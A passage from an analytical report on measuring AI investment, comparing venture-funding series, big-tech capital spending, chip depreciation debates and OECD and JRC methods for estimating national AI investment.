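| Change, 2021–25 | +137% | +1% |

Quid's series starts at about $5 billion in 2013 and rises to $25.7 billion in 2017 and $73.8 billion in 2020. Funding nearly doubles in 2021, falls for two years, recovers to $151.5 billion in 2024 and then more than doubles.

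The OECD's longer list of keywords probably explains much of its high figure for 2021, because a broad definition of AI takes in more of a general boom. Start-ups of all kinds raised more than $800 billion of venture capital worldwide that year, against $427.1 billion in 2025. For 2021, the OECD finds about $25 billion of venture capital for AI companies in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) puts private investment in medical and healthcare AI that year at $11.3 billion. The OECD also finds $147.4 billion for mobility and autonomous vehicles between 2012 and 2022, more than for any other industry.

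If that is right, funding for the wide range of companies that use AI has only recovered, while funding for companies that present themselves as AI companies has more than doubled. But the difference in definitions can't be the full explanation, because a broader definition should give a higher total in every year, and the OECD's total for 2025 is the lower of the two. Something else must have raised Quid's figure or lowered Preqin's, perhaps debt and private equity, or a few very large rounds that the two firms recorded differently.

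Both sources show strong growth since 2023, of 230% in Quid's data and 109% in Preqin's, but measured growth since 2021 depends almost entirely on the source. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) adjusts the Quid series for inflation with the US consumer price index. Adjusted the same way, the OECD's total is lower for 2025 than for 2021.

### One year in four editions

Stanford HAI's figure for 2021 has itself changed a great deal:

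| Edition of the AI Index | Private investment in 2021 | Corporate investment in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $93.5 billion | $176.5 billion |
| 2023 | $125.4 billion | $276.1 billion |
| 2025 | $145.4 billion | $360.7 billion |
| 2026 | $145.4 billion | $360.7 billion |

The private figure rose by 55% after its first publication, and the corporate figure, which includes takeovers, doubled. Stanford HAI explains that Quid keeps adding to the companies it tracks. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the number of private deals recorded for 2021 rose from 2,959 to 4,020, and the number of newly funded companies from 746 to 1,669. The number of deals above $1 billion fell from five to four, so the added money came from smaller deals, which are easier to miss. The total may also grow when a company starts calling itself an AI company, because Quid updates its company information every week and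 may then count the company's earlier funding rounds.

Relabelling may already have changed the figures for generative AI. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition gave $33.9 billion for 2024. From that base, the $170.9 billion for 2025 would be a rise of about 400%, but the 2026 edition describes the rise as more than 200%. If the rise it refers to is between 200% and 300%, the figure for 2024 is now between $43 billion and $57 billion. Total private investment in 2024 hardly changed between the two editions, so most of the addition would have to come from companies already in the data under another label.

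Revisions to the totals have become much smaller. The 2023 edition raised American private investment for 2013–21 by 35%. The 2024 edition put the US total for 2013–23 at $335.2 billion, according to a summary by the AAU, an association of research universities, and the 2025 edition raised that by 8%. The 2026 edition raised the total for 2013–24 by 0.1%. If revisions stay small, the 2025 figures should change less than the first figures for 2021 did.

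Growth calculations should still take both years from the same edition. Using the original figure for 2021 and the latest one for 2025 makes private investment appear to have grown 3.7-fold instead of 2.4-fold. Ratios between countries change less between editions, because revisions add deals in every country. US private investment in 2021 was 3.1 times China's in the first estimate and about 3.2 times in the 2023 edition.

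The figures below are those that Stanford HAI first published for each year, so they are comparable across a row but less so down a column:

| | United States | China | United Kingdom | US as a multiple of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $52.9 billion | $17.2 billion | $4.7 billion | 3.1 |
| 2022 | $47.4 billion | $13.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 3.5 |
| 2023 | $67.2 billion | $7.7 billion | $3.8 billion | 8.7 |
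| 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.5 billion | 11.7 |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $5.9 billion | 23 |

Generative AI accounts for much of the American lead. In 2025, American generative AI companies raised $163.6 billion, Chinese ones $1.5 billion and European ones $3.2 billion. Excluding generative AI, American AI companies raised about 11 times as much as Chinese ones. In the OECD's venture capital data, the ratio for all AI companies is 14 to 1. Neither source includes all the money that Chinese companies receive through guidance funds.

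### Takeovers are not new money

Stanford HAI also publishes a larger total, corporate investment, which reached $581.7 billion in 2025. It consists of the $344.7 billion of private investment, $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions, and about $23 billion of minority stakes and public offerings.

When one company buys another, the price goes to the previous owners, so the acquired company gets none of it to spend on chips or researchers. The buyer may invest more in the business afterwards, but that is separate spending. If the sellers put their proceeds into another AI start-up, the same money is counted twice in a total that includes acquisitions. If the buyer pays in its own shares, no cash changes hands.

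Takeovers also make the labelling problem worse, because the full price counts as AI investment. The largest AI acquisitions of 2022 in Quid's data include Citrix, a remote-work software company, at $17.2 billion, and Avast, an antivirus company, at $8.0 billion. Our World in Data describes the series as covering privately held AI companies, but Citrix and Nuance, a speech-recognition company that Microsoft bought for $19.8 billion, were both publicly traded until they were taken over.

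Different editions can also assign the same takeover to different years. The 2022 edition counted Nuance and Avast under 2021, and the 2023 edition counted them under 2022, presumably because the first used the announcement date and the second used the completion date. The total for acquisitions in 2021 still rose from $72 billion to $119.7 billion after those two deals were removed, and later to $175.4 billion.

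Stanford HAI's investment figures may omit some deals that resemble takeovers. In July 2025, Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license its technology. Google got much of what it would have wanted from an acquisition, but a licence fee fits none of Stanford HAI's four categories.

Public offerings bring a company new money when it sells new shares, but usually much less than the valuation reported in headlines. CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, went public in March 2025 at a valuation of $23 billion, which is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It raised $1.5 billion, and only that sum counts as investment.

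The private total is therefore a much better guide than the corporate one to the new money reaching AI companies. It still doesn't measure what they spent in the year, since a start-up that raises $10 billion in December will spend most of it later. Both totals also leave out large technology companies' own spending on research and data centres.

### A few very large deals

Most of the money goes to a small number of companies. In the OECD's data for 2025, the mean deal is seven times the median, the five largest deals account for about a quarter of the total, and deals above $1 billion account for almost half. The total and the mean imply roughly 7,200 deals. Removing the five largest would lower the mean from $35.8 million to about $27 million.

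Quid's data are similarly lopsided. They contain 28 private deals above $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 in 2024, while 81% of all deals were below $50 million. The boom also reached smaller companies, as the number of newly funded AI companies rose 71% to 3,499.

Because so much of the money is in so few deals, a national total is a poor guide to how easily an ordinary start-up can raise funds. The three deals worth $6.7 billion made up about half of British AI venture capital in 2025. Without them, Britain would have had about $7.1 billion and fallen well behind China. Single deals have less effect on the number of newly funded companies, which in 2025 was 172 in Britain, 161 in China and 1,953 in the United States. The American lead over China is about 12 to 1 by number of companies, half the lead by amount invested.

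Large deals also distort the figures for where the money comes from. The OECD divides each deal equally among the investors' countries, regardless of how much each investor put in. Suppose American funds put $9.9 billion into a start-up and a British fund puts in $100 million. The OECD would record $5 billion from each country, which overstates the British contribution fiftyfold. This could be one reason Britain ranks so high as an investor.

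About 2% of the money comes from investors in the Cayman Islands, though most of it probably originated elsewhere and was routed there for tax reasons. Investors whose country the database doesn't record supplied about $36 billion. Even if all of them were American, the United States would have received $34 billion more than its investors supplied, though the equal split may well have credited some American money to other countries. The totals by recipient country are more reliable because they don't require guessing how much each investor paid.

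### Figures for 2026

As of December 2026, the latest full-year totals are for 2025. Our World in Data expects to update its Quid series in April 2027. It also republishes a series on private-market investment from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Our World in Data (2026) released a version in April that includes deals from the first months of the year, and marks the 2026 data as incomplete.

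Scaling such a partial figure up to a full year is risky when single rounds are so large. If one company raised $40 billion in the first four months, tripling the total would add $80 billion that nobody had invested, equal to almost a quarter of all private AI investment in Quid's data for 2025.

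## Company spending on chips and data centres

The largest technology companies buy most of their AI equipment themselves, so little of this spending appears in data on funding rounds. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. That is about three-fifths of Stanford HAI's figure for private AI investment worldwide in all of 2025, although some of the four companies' spending is unrelated to AI.

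Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. It appears in the cash flow statement when the company pays, but the company deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation over the asset's expected life. A company that buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years pays $6 billion now but deducts $1 billion from each year's profit. This is one reason a company can report a profit while spending more cash than it brings in. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), Meta earned $9.86 billion in the third quarter, but its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, was minus $2.12 billion.

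### The largest spenders

Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the four companies' total for 2025 at about $410 billion. Fitzgerald tracks their plans for 2026, which have grown since January:

| | Spent in Q3 2026 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
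| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, so the October plans imply another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Microsoft told investors in July that component prices had added to its capital spending.

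Alphabet forecast at the end of October 2025 that its capital expenditure for the year would be $91–93 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). That forecast is much safer to use than Stanford HAI's widely read figure of more than $150 billion for Google, which looks badly wrong.

Chinese companies started from a lower base. Tencent reported capex of 76.8 billion yuan (about $11 billion) for 2024, compared with Alphabet's $52.5 billion. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which would average about $18 billion a year.

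### How much of it is AI

Amazon's capex pays for warehouses as well as data centres. When Amazon first announced its plan for 2026, it named AI, chips, robotics and satellites as reasons for the spending, but didn't divide the money between them. Its cloud division, AWS, spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter, or 65% of the company's capex. Most of Amazon's AI servers are presumably in AWS, so 65% is a rough upper limit for the AI share. But AWS also rents out ordinary computing for websites and payroll systems. If AI accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the division's capex, Amazon spent roughly $26 billion to $46 billion on AI that quarter.

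Better bookkeeping would only partly solve this, because customers use AI and ordinary computing together. An AI agent that answers questions about a firm's sales may use AI chips for the language model and ordinary processors for the sales database. Microsoft says that roughly two-thirds of its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly AI chips and ordinary processors, but it doesn't give the share spent on AI.

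A cruder method counts all growth in capex since some earlier year as AI spending. Alphabet's capex will rise from $52.5 billion in 2024 to about $200 billion in 2026, so the method assigns roughly $147 billion to AI. This leaves out what Alphabet already spent on AI in 2024 and wrongly includes growth in ordinary cloud services. Alphabet says the "vast majority" of its recent capex went into technical infrastructure to support AI, so $147 billion is more likely too low than too high.

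### Leases and rented capacity

Companies also lease data centres, through either finance leases or operating leases. A finance lease resembles buying with borrowed money, so the company records the building as an asset. An operating lease is ordinary rental, and the company records the rent as a running cost. Under US rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which many companies take to mean 75% or more.

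An accounting change produced $15 billion of the $20 billion cut to Microsoft's capex plan for 2026. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases but excludes operating leases. In July 2026 the company raised the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's expected life instead of all of it, so many future leases will be classed as operating leases and left out of capex. Fortune (2026) reports that this lowered the plan from $190 billion to $175 billion with no change in actual spending. Microsoft then cut it to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with capacity.

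Even companies that include finance leases in capex count them at different times. Microsoft records the full value when a lease begins, while Meta records the principal as it is paid. A $10 billion lease over 20 years would add $10 billion to Microsoft's first-year figure and an average of $500 million a year to Meta's. A July estimate from FactSet, a financial-data firm, put 2026 capex by the big cloud companies near $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). That estimate may also cover more companies than Fitzgerald's four.

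Meta keeps most of the cost of two large sites out of its capital expenditure, at least during construction. It owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start leasing the buildings in 2028 and 2029. The other owners provide about $33 billion, which belongs in any national total but won't appear in a sum of the technology companies' own purchases.

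AI developers rent most of their computing. Stanford HAI, using data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion. The rented servers are included in the capex of the cloud companies that own them, so adding OpenAI's computing bill to Microsoft's capex would count some of the same machines twice. But a ranking by capex alone makes OpenAI look like a minor investor because it leaves out rent.

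### A German data centre with an American owner

In November 2025 Google announced that it would invest $6.4 billion in cloud infrastructure in Germany from 2026 to 2029, an average of $1.6 billion a year. Stanford HAI's figure for private investment in Germany in 2025, $3.9 billion, leaves out projects like this. If Google goes ahead, the money will appear in Alphabet's capex, which counts as US investment when classified by ownership, though this part would count as German when classified by location.

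The choice matters even more for India, where companies raised $4.1 billion of private AI investment in 2025. Microsoft alone has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure there. Amazon has announced over $35 billion by 2030, though its plan also covers logistics.

Counting investment by location is right for questions about the German power grid, local building work or Germany's capital stock. Location also matters for physical control, since German police can enter a data centre in Frankfurt. Counting investment by ownership is better for showing who will receive the profits, who will lose money if demand is lower than expected, and who decides whether to expand. Legal control is split, because US law can reach data that American companies store abroad.

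Neither basis shows who benefits from the computing. A German hospital may use a model running in Finland, and servers in Frankfurt may train a French company's model. Measuring this would require customer figures by country, which cloud companies seldom publish in useful detail.

Outsiders also struggle to find out where the assets are. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft added 31 data centres across five continents in the second quarter of 2026, but the count doesn't show how large they are. Microsoft has also signed $329.1 billion of data centre leases that haven't started, and BTW Media points out that the disclosure doesn't show which markets will get capacity first.

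### Spending to stand still

Gross investment is everything a country spends on new assets in a period. Net investment is what remains after subtracting depreciation, the value that existing assets lose through wear and obsolescence:

net investment = gross investment − depreciation

Suppose a country has AI servers that cost $60 billion, bought in equal amounts each year, and its companies write them off in equal yearly steps. The table gives the cost of replacing what wears out, and the result if the country spends $15 billion a year:

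| Life of a server | Spending needed to hold the stock steady | Net investment on $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $20 billion | −$5 billion |
| 4 years | $15 billion | Zero |
| 5 years | $12 billion | +$3 billion |
| 6 years | $10 billion | +$5 billion |

If spending stays at $15 billion a year, the capital stock eventually grows to $90 billion in the country whose assets last six years and shrinks to $45 billion in the country whose assets last three. Gross spending is the same in both, so it doesn't show this difference.

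During a boom, most of the machines are new, so the cost of replacing them comes later. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. If the 65% share held for all four American companies, they would buy about $475 billion of short-lived equipment in 2026. Replacing it at the same prices would later cost $79 billion a year if it lasted six years, or $158 billion a year if it lasted three. Each further year of buying at this rate would add the same amount to annual replacement costs, until companies began retiring the oldest machines.

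### How long does an AI chip last?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft depreciated servers over three or four years in the late 2010s. By 2023–24, all three had moved to six years, according to SiliconANGLE. Microsoft's filings still allow a range of two to six years, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

Depreciating chips over more years raises a company's reported profit at first, though the cash spent is the same. On $60 billion of new chips, depreciation is $20 billion a year over three years or $10 billion a year over six, so the longer schedule raises profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the longer schedules are wrong. He estimates, according to National Law Review,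 that moving to two- or three-year schedules would cut the big cloud companies' earnings by more than $176 billion over 2026–28.

A chip can become obsolete before it breaks, so sceptics like Burry don't need to believe that chips fail after three years. Fortune (2026) reports Brightman's argument that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the return that investors require. He thinks AI hardware reaches that point in about three years. Another critic, Jarc, told Fortune (2025) that it takes closer to one or two. He argues that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now releases a new generation every year, and that demand for old chips holds up only because a few companies sell computing to users below cost.

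Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years based on how long they actually use them. Duprey (2026), in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*, reports that the data-centre company CoreWeave points to five-year customer contracts. Carpinelli and colleagues add that a chip too old for training the best models can move to lighter work, and that new data centres usually earn back their cost within a few quarters. Brightman's own numbers lend some support to this last point. He puts the second-year profit on Nvidia's H100 chip at $36,000, a 137% return, so one good year can pay for the chip even if its short life makes the accounts misleading.

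Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Burry had disclosed a large bet that its shares would fall.

Second-hand prices are a more neutral test, though a rough one. *DumpsterCluster (2026)* reports eBay listings from March 2026 for two Nvidia chips: the V100, released in 2017, at $60, down 99.4%, and the A100, released in 2020, at $1,900, down 84.2%. On a six-year depreciation schedule, an A100 bought at release would by then have had only about 3% of its price left on the books, so it was listed for more than its book value. But a company that paid the same price in March 2023 would still have had half of it on the books, while the chip was listed for only 16% of that price. CoreWeave claims that older chips resell at 95%, which is incompatible with these listings unless it means the price of renting them out again.

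Companies disagree about how long servers last. Amazon raised its estimate from five years to six in January 2024, then shortened it for some servers in 2025. Meta lengthened its estimate in 2025, which reduced its expected depreciation for that year by about $2.9 billion, according to shittysits in the investment newsletter *The Useful Life Question*. Six years seems defensible for the A100, but it is still a forecast for newer chips, since even the H100, released in 2022, won't be six years old until 2028. A careful estimate of a country's stock should therefore give results for both three- and six-year lives.

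### When the supplier funds the customer

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer, as Amazon has done with Anthropic, which rents Amazon's cloud. If a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to produce, the $10 billion appears in venture capital data, the developer's capex and the chip maker's sales. But the chip maker has in effect swapped chips for shares at a net cash cost of $3 billion, and no outside investor has put in any money.

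When a chip supplier funds a developer's purchase of its chips, capex alone still gives a reasonable idea of the equipment bought, provided the price was fair. It may not be, because a developer spending its supplier's money may not bargain hard. Adding the funding round to the capex counts the same money twice, so a $10 billion purchase appears as $20 billion. Such a purchase is also weak evidence of demand, because it is unclear whether the developer would have bought the chips with money from other investors.

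At Microsoft, at least, circular deals inflate expectations of future demand more than current revenue. The company is a large shareholder in OpenAI, which made up 45% of Microsoft's signed but undelivered orders in early 2026, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The total had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion by the end of June, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. However, nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than developers of leading AI models.

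A company's profit can also increase when its shares in another company rise in value, even if no customer pays for more computing. Microsoft, for example, recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in one quarter.

### Dollars and computing power

Even a perfect count of AI capex would not measure computing power. *CEO-DC (2025)* lists release prices for Nvidia's data centre chips that rise from $9,500 for the V100 in 2017 to $44,250 for the B200 in 2024. At those prices, $1 billion would buy about 105,000 V100s or 22,600 B200s. But Nvidia rates the B200 at about 18 times the speed of the V100 for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so the B200s could do almost four times as much work. These figures exclude the cost of buildings, power supply and networking.

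Companies that design their own chips get more computing for their money, because they pay the cost of production instead of Nvidia's price. Amazon says its chip business would have annual sales of about $50 billion if it were an independent company selling this year's output to AWS and other customers. Amazon's capex presumably counts the chips it uses itself at cost, so comparing capex understates its computing power relative to a company that buys from Nvidia.

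Since 2022, US export controls have limited which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. If the chips a Chinese company can buy do half as much computing per dollar as an American rival's, $20 billion of its capex buys as much computing as $10 billion of the rival's. But the company may rent advanced chips in another country, and its capex does not include that computing. Chinese capex can therefore overstate or understate the computing that Chinese developers use.

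Efficiency gains let companies do more with the machines they already have. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let it serve over ten times as many requests on the same budget. Microsoft attributes part of its faster cloud growth in the second quarter of 2026 to getting more out of its existing processors.

Capex also comes well before the computing it pays for. Amazon says it spends cash on land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, so some of the record spending of late 2026 will not produce usable computing until 2028.

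## Estimates of a country's total AI investment

Adding up government budgets, funding rounds and capital expenditure doesn't give a country's total investment in AI, because the figures overlap and leave out most of what ordinary companies spend. They don't include, for example, what an insurer spends on its in-house AI team. In their 2025 study for the OECD and the European Commission, Fonteneau and colleagues therefore work from the top down, starting with official totals for broad kinds of spending such as software.

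### The method and its results

For each country, the calculation is

total AI investment = E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E₁₀a₁₀

where E is everything the country spends on an item and a is the AI intensity coefficient, the estimated AI share of that spending. The ten items give these results for the EU in 2023 (ICT stands for information and communication technology):

| Item | Coefficient | AI investment |
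|---|---|---|
| Pay of ICT specialists | AI specialists as a share of ICT specialists | €101.3 billion |
| Software and databases | AI patents relative to ICT patents | €67.0 billion |
| Research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents and of scientific publications | €33.4 billion |
| Computer hardware | AI patents relative to ICT patents | €15.3 billion |
| Telecommunications equipment | AI patents relative to ICT patents | €13.1 billion |
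| Organisational capital (a firm's knowledge of how to run itself) | AI's share of all patents | €11.2 billion |
| Brand | AI's share of all patents | €6.0 billion |
| Design | AI's share of all patents | €5.7 billion |
| Corporate training | AI's share of all patents | €3.7 billion |
| Pay of university teachers | AI's share of degree programmes | €0.3 billion |

German R&D shows how one item in the total is estimated. AI accounted for 2.5% of German patents and 15.1% of German scientific publications, an average of 8.8%. Applying that average to the roughly €123 billion Germany invested in R&D of all kinds gives an estimate of €10.8 billion for AI R&D. Using patents alone would give €3.1 billion, and using publications alone would give €18.5 billion.

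The estimated EU total is €257 billion, with a range of €220–294 billion. Germany, France and the Netherlands account for about half of it. Skills (the two pay items and training) make up 41% of the total. Private investment makes up 73%, but this share is based on industry rather than ownership. Public administration, education and health count as public and all other industries as private, so a private hospital's spending is counted as public and a state-owned railway's as private.

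For countries outside the EU, the data cover only R&D and a category Fonteneau and colleagues call "data and equipment", which consists of hardware, software and telecommunications equipment. In 2023, the United States invested about €90 billion in AI R&D, 2.7 times as much as the EU, and €224 billion in data and equipment, compared with the EU's €95 billion.

The American R&D figure looks too high, probably because the method applies too large an AI share to American research. Fonteneau and colleagues attribute 26% of the figure, or about €23 billion, to the public sector. That is far more than the $1.8 billion that US agencies requested for fiscal year 2023 or the $4.0 billion in grants that Stanford HAI counted. The €23 billion also includes research that universities and hospitals fund themselves, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

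### Patents as a stand-in for spending

Eight of the ten items, worth 60% of the total, rely at least partly on patents. If 20% of software patents involve AI, 20% of all spending on software counts as AI investment. This assumes that AI's share of patents matches its share of the products on sale, and that customers buy AI and non-AI products in the same proportions as they are offered. In France, about a fifth of what an insurer pays to renew its payroll software would count as AI investment, even if the software contains no AI.

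Patent counts are also a poor guide to spending because a patent worth millions counts the same as a worthless one, and some companies keep their methods secret or publish them as open source instead of patenting them. Patent rules also differ between countries, and Fonteneau and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem when comparing the EU with the rest of the world.

Comparisons of AI investment can mislead even when two countries have nearly the same AI share, because their total recorded software investment may differ. France has €18.9 billion of AI investment in software and databases and Germany has €6.1 billion, though the AI share is 20.7% in France and 20.5% in Germany. The gap comes from recorded software investment of every kind, which is about €91 billion in France and €30 billion in Germany. Fonteneau and colleagues instead attribute the French figure to the country's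 thriving AI start-ups.

The method gives implausible results for some smaller countries. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so seven of their ten items are zero. Slovenia's total is €69 million, compared with €1.2 billion for neighbouring Croatia. Romania's total is still €3.8 billion, nearly all of it pay, because its coefficient for ICT specialists is 57%. These estimates would mean that more than half of Romania's ICT specialists work on AI while its companies buy no AI software, which is hard to believe.

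Lithuania has the opposite problem. Its coefficient for data and equipment is 1.33 because it had more AI patents than ICT patents. The two categories are defined separately, so an AI patent need not be an ICT patent. Lithuania's estimated AI investment in software is therefore €1.74 billion, which is more than its total software investment of about €1.30 billion.

The patent data also end in 2021, so the 2023 estimate uses AI's share of patents from before ChatGPT's release. By this measure, EU investment in AI data and equipment fell in 2023, largely because that share had declined. Worldwide venture funding for generative AI rose more than fivefold that year.

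Fonteneau and colleagues could not find the number of degree programmes in each country, so they assume that every university offers 200. This is one of their crudest assumptions, but it has little effect on the EU total. If the true number were 100, AI's share of programmes would double, which would add only €0.3 billion.

### Wages as investment

The pay of ICT specialists matters far more, because it makes up 39% of the total. Official statistics don't count AI specialists separately, so Fonteneau and colleagues estimate their share from the number of places in university programmes with AI content in 2020–21. This measure counts students rather than workers, and a graduate of a course with some AI content may become an ordinary web developer. For Germany, the method gives an AI share of 24%, so about €31 billion of a €128 billion pay bill counts as AI investment.

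In the national accounts, most wages count as a running cost. Fonteneau and colleagues argue that AI is still so immature that all of a specialist's time may count as investment. This is reasonable for someone building a company's first AI system, but less so for someone who maintains an existing chatbot.

Including wages can also count the same spending twice. Statisticians often value software that a company writes for itself by the share of its developers' pay that went into writing it, so the pay of a developer who builds an AI system for her employer can be counted once as wages and again as software. Fonteneau and colleagues describe no correction for this. Without the pay of specialists and teachers, the EU total would be about €155 billion.

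The method also leaves out investment in power supply for data centres, and it probably misses much of the AI that companies in less advanced countries buy from abroad.

### How wide the range should be

Fonteneau and colleagues tested their results in two ways. The first test reduced the role of patents by averaging them with other indicators, such as the share of AI specialists in the case of software and equipment. The EU total fell by only 6%, to €242 billion, but France's total fell by 17% and the Netherlands' by 20%, while Romania's rose by 77%. The test is less demanding than it looks, because it left R&D and the pay of specialists and teachers unchanged, and these make up more than half of the total.

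The second test produced the range of €220–294 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries, which understates the variation when the coefficient is a small percentage. For example, AI's share of all patents averages 3.1% across the EU's members, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying 3.1% by 1 ± 0.023 gives 3.0–3.2%, whereas adding and subtracting 2.3 points gives 0.8–5.4%. The published range is therefore much too narrow, even before allowing for doubts about whether patents measure spending.

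### Measuring spending by its results

Patents and publications are outputs of research, so an estimate of AI investment based on them partly reflects what the investment produced. Suppose two countries each spend €100 billion on R&D, of which €5 billion goes to AI. AI makes up 4% of both patents and publications in the first country and 8% in the second, because the second has better AI researchers. The method would put AI investment at €4 billion in the first country and €8 billion in the second. Anyone who then compared these estimates with AI patents would conclude that the second country produced twice as many patents by investing twice as much, when both countries invested the same amount.

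Such a correlation is only partly circular, because the broad spending totals and specialists' pay don't depend on AI patents. But the method can't identify a country that spent heavily on AI and got little for it, because weak results lower the estimate of what it spent.

The correlations that Fonteneau and colleagues report between their items have a similar weakness. Corporate training and R&D have a correlation of 0.92 across countries, which they interpret as a sign that the two kinds of AI investment complement each other. But both items use AI's share of patents, and both tend to be larger in larger countries, so Germany would rank far above Malta on both even if training did nothing for research.

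### The same ten items at a sixteenth of the total

The European Commission's earlier estimate of €12.7–16 billion for 2020 came from its Joint Research Centre (JRC). Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, used the same ten items and the same two-step calculation, which both teams took from Nepelski and Sobolewski's *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies* (2020). The difference lies mostly in how much of each item the two teams treat as AI:

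| Coefficient | JRC | OECD–Commission, average across countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents relative to ICT patents | 1.31% (worldwide) | 27.9% |
| AI's share of all patents, for training, brand, design and organisational capital | 0.2% (worldwide) | 3.1% |
| AI specialists among ICT specialists | 1.05% (average) | 15.6% |
| AI's share of degree programmes | 2.7% (average) | 0.4% |

Differences in two coefficients explain roughly three-quarters of the gap between the OECD's and the JRC's estimates for the EU. The EU spent about €440 billion on data and equipment of all kinds in 2023. The OECD counts €95 billion of that as AI investment, but at the JRC's 1.31% the AI part is just under €6 billion. ICT specialists in the EU earned about €640 billion, of which the OECD counts €101 billion, but at the JRC's 1.05% the AI part is about €7 billion. Using the JRC's coefficients for both items reduces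 the OECD's EU total from €257 billion to about €73 billion.

Some of the difference between the coefficients may be real, because AI was becoming more common. The JRC's higher estimate uses patents from 2010–18, while the OECD's uses patents from 2021. Comparing estimates for a single year mostly removes the effect of growth. For 2019, the growth rates in Fonteneau and colleagues imply about €70 billion for R&D, software, hardware and telecommunications equipment, while the JRC's 2022 report implies at most €12.5 billion for all ten items, less than a fifth as much.

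The JRC's estimates also changed with its method. Its previous *AI Watch* report put investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion, while the 2022 report implies €10.6–12.5 billion for the same year. For the 2022 report, the JRC added scientific publications to its R&D coefficient, which probably explains some of the increase.

Whether the EU has met its AI investment target depends on how the investment is measured. In 2018 the Commission set a goal of €20 billion a year. The JRC estimates that the EU had reached 64–80% of that by 2020. The OECD estimates that AI investment in data and equipment alone was already about €20 billion in 2015.

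Comparisons between countries are more reliable than the totals. Evas and colleagues find that the United States invested about twice as much as the EU in 2020, and Fonteneau and colleagues find that it invested 2.4 times as much in 2023, though for a somewhat different set of items. But the JRC applies the same worldwide patent ratio to both economies, so for software and equipment its comparison shows only that the United States spends about twice as much on ICT in general.

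The true EU figure for 2023 probably lies between the two estimates. Neither method is accurate enough to say where.

### AI in the official accounts

Official statistics should eventually remove some of this guesswork. The new System of National Accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, has a separate entry for AI. Much AI spending already counts as investment in software or R&D, so the new entry mainly shows that spending separately.

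The rules for AI come from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. As Fonteneau and colleagues summarise it, the value of an AI system excludes the cost of compiling its training data, which belongs to a separate asset, and the cost of regular data services, which is a running cost. Statisticians value AI at cost only if a company builds it for itself. They will value purchased AI at its market price, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*.

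Suppose a company spends €60 million on staff and computing to build a model, €30 million on compiling the training data, and €10 million a year on a news feed that keeps the model's answers up to date. The €60 million, plus a mark-up, is investment in AI. The €30 million is investment in data, and the €10 million isn't investment.

The new treatment of data will probably change GDP more than the new entry for AI, because the previous rules did not count the data that companies collect for themselves as an asset. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, plans to start counting it in 2028 (BEA, 2026). Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, find that counting data as an asset raises the contribution of IT-related capital to growth between 2002 and 2024 by about a third. The new definition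 will raise measured American investment, so measuring growth from before 2028 to after it will require revised figures for the earlier years.

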